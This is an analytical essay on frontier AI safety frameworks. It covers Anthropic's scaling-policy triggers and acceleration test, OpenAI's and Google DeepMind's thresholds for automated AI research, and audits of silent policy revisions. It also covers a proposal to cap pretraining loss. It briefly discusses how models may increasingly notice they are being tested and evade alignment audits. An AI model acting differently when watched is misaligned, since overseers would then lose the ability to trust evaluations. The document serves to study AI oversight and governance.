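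In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and asked its staff for informal forecasts of the next round of test results. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. The definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) show that Anthropic measured effective compute on pretrained models. It had no metric for gains from later training, so it tracked them only by elapsed time. When reinforcement learning became a major source of improvement, the fourfold trigger stopped covering much of what made new models better. Only the six-month clause would have required new tests after a gain like the one from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3.

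The overshoot clause also had a more basic problem in practice, since it can hardly come into force if Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has overshot a threshold. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing such tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, which was prudent but did not settle whether a threshold had been passed.

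### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. The announcement explains the rewrite at length but does not mention that the fourfold trigger is gone. In version 3.4, the trigger appears only in the changelog entry for October 2024. An outsider cannot tell from either document whether Anthropic lost confidence in effective compute or merely found it inconvenient.

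A calendar schedule covers gains from any source, including reinforcement learning, but it becomes coarser as progress speeds up. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, effective compute rises fourfold in a little under five months. In six months it rises nearly sixfold, which is about the size of the original buffer. If progress ran at twice that rate, the fourfold rule would require a test every ten weeks, whereas effective compute would rise 35-fold between two Risk Reports six months apart.

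Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. These analyses could reveal a sudden jump, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic decides when it applies. Version 3.4 also does not require any forecast of test results, although even the informal practice of 2024 did.

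### What counts as "dramatic acceleration"

The policy's one numerical test of a trend concerns AI systems that do AI research. If they did enough of this research, each generation of models might speed up the next, and every other danger on Anthropic's list could arrive before the safeguards. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or when there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

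The 2025 versions quantify this acceleration. Anthropic multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for later training, which gave the 35-fold baseline. Two years of progress at that rate, achieved in one year, would be a 35²-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to a threshold of 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If it were 2 instead, the baseline would be 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold.

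Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the idea but dropped the figure. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, version 3.1 specified that it meant AI progress, compared with the rate the company would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research.

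The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

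"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold, and its doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9 months.

The example also shows why AI progress speeds up less than research does. Automated researchers can improve algorithms, but they cannot quickly build more chip factories. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one, so research on algorithms would have to run at triple speed for the overall pace of AI progress to double.

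The comparison with past rates is new in version 3.4 and can change whether the threshold is crossed. Suppose a capability index has risen 15 points a year for years and still does, but would now rise only 6 points without AI's help. The threshold is arguably crossed under version 3.1, because AI has more than doubled the rate, but not under version 3.4, because the index is rising no faster than before. Anthropic added the comparison because the trend in such a case may well continue instead of accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

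The three-generation requirement applies only to the historical baseline. The policy does not state how long the doubled rate must last or which index should measure it.

### Two answers for one model

Anthropic soon had to apply the test. On 7 April 2026, five days after version 3.1 took effect, it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, calculated from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then selected only its own models that had set a new high on the index. It fitted one straight line to their scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to their scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

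| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A third breakpoint gave a ratio in between. So the same scores show either slightly less than a doubling or more than a quadrupling, depending on where the analyst starts the second line.

With the later breakpoint, that line depends on little more than two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the gain would have been spread over three months and the ratio would have fallen to about 2.9. The earlier breakpoint averages over more models, so the ratio is steadier but slower to show a real change. Either choice is defensible, but a threshold of 2 means little unless someone chooses the breakpoint before seeing the scores.

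The scores were also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest source of doubt. Anthropic read the trajectory as having bent upward, by an amount that varied considerably with the method, but did not know whether the bend would last. The next release gave some reason to doubt that it would. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model announced nine days later, was one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 did not set a new high, so it is not included in the slope calculation.

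Anthropic concluded that the acceleration did not count, because AI had not caused it. Its staff traced the gains they could identify to human research, and the people involved said in interviews that the models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, since the details were commercially and scientifically sensitive. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own had proved overstated when examined. The company also pointed out that the slope measures past progress, so Mythos Preview could not have caused the speedup in its own development. That is a fair defence of the verdict on this model, but it also means that the slope can reveal automated research only after a further generation of models exists.

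The remaining argument was quantitative. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this translated into less than a doubling of overall progress, since experiments also need compute, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If overall progress rises as a power of researchers' productivity, these figures can be checked against each other:

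progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e

If a productivity multiplier of 40 yields a progress multiplier of 2, the exponent e is about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity uplift multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same uplift would double it. Both inputs are uncertain, because the system card gives no figure for the exponent and the productivity answers came from an informal poll.

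The cause of faster progress matters less for a safety plan than it does in Anthropic's test. On the older trend of about 14 points a year, a score almost six points above the line is five months early. Safeguards that need those five months will be late whether people or machines did the research. Anthropic's attribution rule makes sense for detecting self-improving AI, but a doubling caused by human ingenuity or a larger supply of chips would disrupt every schedule in the policy without meeting any of its conditions.

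### What the Risk Reports rest on

Anthropic became less confident during 2026 that its models had not automated its research. In February it wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold, the replacement of an entry-level researcher, was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In April it judged that Mythos Preview had not automated its research, but it was less confident in this verdict than for any previous model and relied mostly on its daily use of the model.

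Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Its agreement rested on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field.

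The main problem was that Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had outgrown most of the automated tests. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this range is far too wide to support a claim of very low risk. Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

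METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration, because AI could run all the experiments and do all the engineering while people only chose the direction. It recommended earlier indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on various research inputs. These would suit a refutation condition better than a survey, since a forecaster can extrapolate them and an auditor can check them.

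In an updated review, METR withdrew its objection to the count of survey answers, which it expected Anthropic to correct. Its other significant objections stood. The review was limited by Anthropic's power to veto its publication, although Anthropic did not use the veto and requested no redactions. METR wants to end this general veto in future reviews.

In its August report, Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In the same 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had made its research significantly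 faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026).

This is a problem for a doubling test, because if the best tests stop registering improvement, the measured rate of progress can flatten while real progress accelerates. Anthropic's candour still has value. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a good deal that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. A plan can also easily state in advance that once models score near the maximum on a test, the developer can no longer use that test to claim that they are safe.

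### The promise to pause alone

Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's commitment to hold back its own models regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Because the total risk depends on every developer, the world may then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

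Anthropic reversed in steps its position that competitors' conduct could not justify weaker safeguards. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, a position meant to avoid a race to the bottom. By 2025 a note in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Since 2026 the strictest safeguards have been recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

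Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case too, but nobody could show that it had failed to consider one.

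The collective-action argument depends on how competitors respond, since a lone pause achieves little if they carry on. Anthropic's history offers some evidence that they do respond, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But publishing a framework is far easier than halting development, so this is only weak evidence that they would follow a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, raises the opposite concern, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, though, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

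The argument also depends on Anthropic being at risk of falling behind. In August an analyst quoted by Axios called the company "essentially in the lead right now" and worried that it would pull further ahead if others slowed down and it did not pause internally. If the analyst was right, Anthropic had a weaker case than in February for continuing on the grounds that less careful companies would otherwise set the pace.

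### The policy against the six parts

The old testing schedule and the new doubling test fail as refutation conditions in different places.

| Part | Fourfold trigger, version 1.0 | Doubling test, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Implied: no leap from undetectable to dangerous within a sixfold rise | None stated |
| Measured quantity | Tests of dangerous abilities | "Aggregate capabilities", with no index named |
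| Forecast and range | Internal forecasts before each run; no public range | A baseline rate without AI's help; no current figure or range |
| Deviation that counts | One model past the next safety level during training | Twice the baseline, plausibly because of AI; no duration |
| Revision | Lock down the model and update the policy, for example with more frequent tests | Stronger safeguards; no change to the schedule |
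| Who decides | Anthropic's executives, with board approval for changes to the policy | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The fourfold trigger provided better for revision, because if the schedule had failed, the schedule itself would have changed. The doubling test specifies the size of the deviation more exactly, but it functions as a capability threshold. Crossing the threshold calls for measures that Anthropic has already planned, including security research, fuller records of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. It does not oblige the company to publish those reports more often or introduce its other safeguards sooner. Anthropic judges its own results in both cases, although since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, has been able to demand an external review.

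Neither version specifies what should change if progress is slower than expected, though this is mostly harmless for a safety framework. Under the 2023 rules, a slowdown would have made the tests that depended on compute less frequent, while the quarterly tests continued. Under version 3.4, the reports continue, and the changelog states that constant or slowing progress does not cross the threshold.

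The test should include a provision for slowdowns in compute growth, which can mask faster algorithmic progress. Suppose automated research raises the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to 27-fold, while a chip shortage keeps training compute flat. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is one and a half times the baseline rate in Anthropic's example and does not meet the test. If chip supplies recover the following year and training compute again grows threefold, effective compute grows 81-fold that year. It then crosses the threshold without warning, a year after AI transformed the research.

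## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define dangerously fast AI research by comparing it with past progress, as Anthropic does with its doubling test. OpenAI set its threshold at five times the speed of 2024. Google DeepMind began with a factor of three, lowered it to two and then removed the number. Neither framework includes a measurement of the past rate, so outsiders cannot check whether progress has crossed either threshold.

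### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025 and in May 2026 still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development of a model that reaches Critical.

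Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in self-improvement in two ways. It can be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It can also cause a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustain that pace for several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. In either case, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

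This test has a size, a rough duration and a severe consequence, but its baseline is vague. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation normally took 20. It released o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, 19 weeks apart. But it had released a preview of o1 in September and announced o3 in December, 14 weeks apart. A future generation that took three and a half weeks would be fast enough by the first pair of dates but not by the second.

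The duration requirement prevents a false alarm over one quick release, but it also delays confirmation. At five times the 2024 speed, fifteen months' worth of progress would happen in the three months before OpenAI could confirm the acceleration. The leading indicator is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework specifies no test for it.

A sustained doubling or tripling of speed would disrupt every safety schedule without meeting the fivefold test. It might meet the High threshold, which requires tighter security. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. But the framework does not record what they could do in 2024, and that becomes harder to reconstruct each year.

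According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. Two months later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a good engineer's, each researcher would in effect have three assistants. The two statements may be compatible, since the agents' work may be simpler, or newer models may have done it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how OpenAI counts a day's work.

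OpenAI's framework also relies on forecasts that it does not state. It requires OpenAI to assess minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and to add safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical capability. An unexpectedly capable update has exceeded a forecast, which is the kind of event a refutation condition would specify. The framework then requires OpenAI to assess the model, but not to correct the forecast.

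OpenAI wrote in the framework in 2025 that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical, a prediction that has since been tested. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

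On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, still linked to the April 2025 update of its framework, so OpenAI seems to have reached Critical before publishing the revision it had expected to make first. The late revision did not leave Astra unprotected, because OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards for it. But the framework attached no consequence to missing this expectation, so the failed forecast changed nothing by itself.

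### How Google DeepMind's numbers disappeared

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute, which it defined in terms of scaling laws, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the Chinchilla recipe, in which model size and training data grow in equal proportion, since the square root of six is about 2.4.

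Google DeepMind planned to design tests that would give warning at least a sixfold rise in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If the danger started at 600 units, the warning had to come by 100. A model tested at 99 units might give no warning, and the next test, after a sixfold rise, would come at 594. With the same buffer, Anthropic's fourfold steps would have put the next test at 396, leaving room for about 50% more growth before the danger. Google DeepMind's schedule had almost no room for error, so it depended even more on abilities growing predictably with effective compute.

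After nine months, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the testing interval with a promise in version 2.0 to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also removed from its list of future work a plan to forecast when models would reach its thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change. The 2023 trial version of its framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such trigger, and its list of twelve key changes does not include the removal.

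Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. When later training produces a new version of the model, the company checks whether the gains, including those from reinforcement learning, are large enough to require another assessment. However, the explicit deadline is an external release, while automated AI research would take place inside the company. To judge the danger from such research, Google DeepMind may also use evidence about how much AI is speeding up its own work.

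Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework contains one clause that comes close to a refutation condition. Under it, the company may test more often, or adjust the scores that count as a warning, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The clause includes an assumption (the buffer covers the progress between tests) and a sensible revision if that assumption fails. To turn it into a refutation condition, the company would have to publish the size of the buffer and the rate of progress it allows for, and replace "may" with "will".

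The threshold for AI-driven research changed along with the schedule:

- In May 2024 it was a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast.
- In February 2025 it was a model that can accelerate AI progress substantially, or already has, for example to twice the rates of 2020–2024.
- Since September 2025 it has been a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially compared with "historical rates".

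Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in announcing the September version that it had "sharpened" its definitions. For this threshold, it had removed the number, the dates and the word "can". Without "can", a model crosses the threshold only once the acceleration has happened. An actual acceleration is easier to verify than a potential one, but waiting for it gives no advance warning.

A baseline without fixed dates can also rise over time. Suppose a capability index gained 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, 20 points a year in 2025 and 2026, and 25 points in 2027. The 2027 gain is two and a half times the 2020–2024 rate but only a quarter above the 2025–2026 rate. Either period could serve as the historical baseline, but 2027 shows a substantial acceleration only when compared with the earlier one.

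The consequence of crossing the threshold is also milder than OpenAI's halt. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the model and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or putting it to high-risk uses inside the company. The company does not have to reduce deployment risks before developing the model further. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

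### Three times the pace of software progress

The research group Forethought has proposed a threshold of three times the 2020–23 pace of software progress, meaning improvements that don't come from more computing hardware. If software efficiency doubled every nine months in those years, the threshold would be a doubling every three months.

A threshold of three times the normal rate of algorithmic progress looks more permissive than a doubling of overall progress, but the two may be about the same. In Anthropic's example, where compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, overall progress doubles when algorithms improve at triple speed. With Anthropic's 2025 estimates (4.2-fold growth from compute and 8.4-fold from algorithms and later training), doubling overall progress requires algorithms and later training to improve about 2.7 times as fast. By this arithmetic, Google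 DeepMind's change from three times algorithmic progress to twice overall progress may not have weakened the threshold, but its later removal of the number did.

The main argument for measuring software separately is that it can detect faster research even during a chip shortage. Anthropic's test could miss a 27-fold gain from algorithms in a year when compute didn't grow, but that gain would immediately exceed a threefold software threshold.

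Measuring software progress is harder than timing model releases. Researchers must estimate how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance, and the estimate can vary with the task and the amount of compute. A developer can run these comparisons on its own models, but outsiders would need its methods and training data to do the same. Forethought's threshold can be checked only if someone publishes the 2020–23 estimate with its range and repeats the calculation the same way each year.

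### What the other developers promise

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the 2025 versions and found that nine specified how often to test and all twelve had a rule for updating the framework. In the table, "stated" means METR found such a provision.

| Developer | What prompts a new assessment | Rule for revising the framework |
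|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Review at least once a year |
| Google DeepMind | First external release of a frontier model; large gains in later versions | Review at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that the framework is adequate |
| Microsoft | Frequency stated | Discussion at least every twelve months; every six until 2026 |
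| Naver | Launch of a system; until 2026, every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance | Stated |
| Magic | A score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark | Stated |
| Amazon, G42, Meta | Frequency stated | Stated |
| Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | No frequency stated | Stated |

Assumptions about scaling are harder to find than either kind of rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state in their current frameworks how fast they expect abilities to grow with compute or over time. Naver, a South Korean internet company, called for testing after a sixfold gain in performance in its 2024 framework, which makes sense only if danger grows with performance and smaller gains are safe. It replaced that rule in July 2026 with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

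Despite its title, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The thresholds therefore do not rely on compute to indicate danger, but Meta cannot tell from them how much time it has before a model crosses one.

An annual review is a poor substitute for a refutation condition. A company that reviews its framework every December may wait until then to respond to a forecast that fails in January, and it can complete the review without asking whether any forecast failed. Google DeepMind's rule is better because it allows an early review, but the company decides what counts as a reason to doubt its framework.

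The nonprofit SaferAI examined the frameworks more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It graded all twelve on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the four parts of the assessment bear on triggers and revision:

| Part of the assessment | Why it matters here | Median | Best practice combined |
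|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting limits on risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring against thresholds set in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what becomes public | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve. The large gap in governance suggests that developers could quickly improve their rules on who decides, because usable examples already exist. On thresholds, however, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

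SaferAI graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and the grading involved judgment. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all issued new versions of their frameworks since the assessment came out in December 2025.

### Revisions that readers cannot see

SaferAI also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers' own accounts of a revision reported such changes. It traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

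The study then classed each material change as announced, partly announced or silent. A partly announced change is one where the developer named the kind of commitment affected but not what happened to it. The two rates are:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published some account of their revisions for eight of the pairs. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. One of these revisions replaced a numerical limit on a model's rate of dishonest answers with a general statement about acceptable risk.

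Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, developers did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the affected area about as often in both cases, but were less likely to say what had changed when they had loosened a commitment.

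For triggers and thresholds, the strict rate was 60% and the lenient rate 18%. Readers usually had some hint that a trigger or threshold had changed, but often could not tell how. Google DeepMind's removal of the twofold figure counts as partly announced because the company mentioned changing its definitions, as does Anthropic's removal of the fourfold trigger because Anthropic announced the new reporting schedule.

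These percentages depend on many judgments, most of them first made by Anthropic's Claude. The study's author reviewed selected and disputed entries, and other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. No human other than the author coded the changes independently, and the models were coding Anthropic's policy as well as its competitors'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the additional models agreed with the final codes at about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

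The strict rate is the more stable of the two. A second review of disputed cases moved many changes from silent to partly announced, which helped bring the lenient rate down from 53% to 30% but lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate does fall to 49% when the coder counts by section instead of by commitment. The count of weakened commitments includes those that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

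The headline rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The study traced one of these in full and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision did not fully announce two of them. But the company published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, which dropped the compute trigger.

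Some changes don't come with a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered file still labelled version 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of existing frontier models. The new file omitted "match or", so it no longer covered models that only matched those abilities.

Unannounced removal would be especially damaging to a refutation condition, because outsiders are supposed to be able to infer from the lack of an alarm that the forecast still holds. The invented developer's board, for example, must delay its next large training run if capability scores exceed the forecast range in two tests in a row. The first high score arrives in month three. In month five the company replaces the condition with a promise to monitor trends, saying it has "clarified its approach to forecasting". The second high score arrives in month six.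 Under the old framework the board would have 30 days to order the delay, but under the new one it has no obligation, so anyone who compares the company's conduct with its current framework will find no broken promise.

The company might have had a good reason for the change, for instance that the index no longer measured its best models accurately. Readers can judge that reason only if they know what the company removed. California and the EU already require developers to explain revisions, but *Silent Revision* argues that developers should also have to list every material change and its direction.

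A list would show that a condition had been removed, but would not prevent its removal. A developer could still drop a condition it was about to meet unless the condition required public notice before removal and stayed in force for any run of tests already under way.

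## The 2026 proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss

A safety framework binds only the developer that adopts it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. The developers would agree on a limit for pretraining loss, alongside other measurements, and promise not to train models past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Loss falls as models improve, so a model crosses the limit when its loss goes below it. The developers would then set further limits in the same way.

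To support the proposal, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. By November the company had reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He published the figures even though they gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, because he thought shared safety measures were urgent.

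### The forecast as a test

Pachocki chose the window of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress. The range has no special mathematical significance, because the typical probability that a model assigns to the right token rises smoothly as loss falls, from 40% at a loss of 0.91 to 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

The forecast concerns what happens at a given loss and has no date, so it is compatible with either fast or slow progress. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, 0.156 a year, a developer at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 about seven weeks later. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years.

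The forecast also doesn't specify the capabilities. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what they would be and that "we may not be testing for them today". This makes the forecast very hard to refute. If a model at 0.68 did nothing new on existing tests, a supporter could say that nobody had tested for the right thing. The forecast would also be too easy to confirm, because when models improve this fast, some striking new ability is likely to appear in almost any window.

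The mathematics results at 0.76 don't help much either, since OpenAI matched them to a loss afterwards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The idea of a loss threshold has some support. Du (2024) found tasks on which language models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, which was the same for all these tasks. Loss predicted performance regardless of the model's size. But a threshold found in finished models for known tasks is little evidence about unknown tasks at a loss that no model has reached.

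OpenAI could turn the forecast into a proper test before any model reaches 0.70. For example, it could name ten tasks that no existing model can do and predict that the first model below 0.68 will do at least three of them within six months of finishing training. An outside evaluator would run the tasks. If the model did none of them, the forecast would have failed, and the developers would need another justification for a limit at 0.70.

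A success would still leave the cause unclear, because reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining would also have improved. The evaluator could check this by giving the same later training to two pretrained models, one at 0.72 and one at 0.68. If both could then do the three tasks, the drop in loss did not cause the success. A model at 0.80 that did most of the ten tasks would be a bigger problem for the proposal, because a limit at 0.70 would have allowed it.

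Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. No outcome can contradict that claim. He expected today's main methods of auditing models' alignment to work less well as loss falls, and models to become better at noticing that they are being trained or tested. Evaluators could check these last two claims against each new model, because each predicts a direction of change.

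### Why laboratories' losses are not comparable

Developers use programs called tokenizers to cut text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900 nats. The first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 1,300, so their losses are 0.90 and 0.69 nats per token. The second model seems to have reached Pachocki's window, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

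This matters for a shared limit because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out on the day of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it than they are. Defenders of the proposal replied that it was not yet a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the adjustment, since dividing the 900 nats by the number of characters in the passage, instead of the number of tokens, gives both models the same result.

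The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on 4 December and said that readers could compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. The slopes also depend on the units, however. If both models in the example reduce their total error by 90 nats, the first one's loss falls by 0.09 and the second one's by 0.07. A ratio within one company's series, such as OpenAI's sevenfold speedup, is safer because the units cancel.

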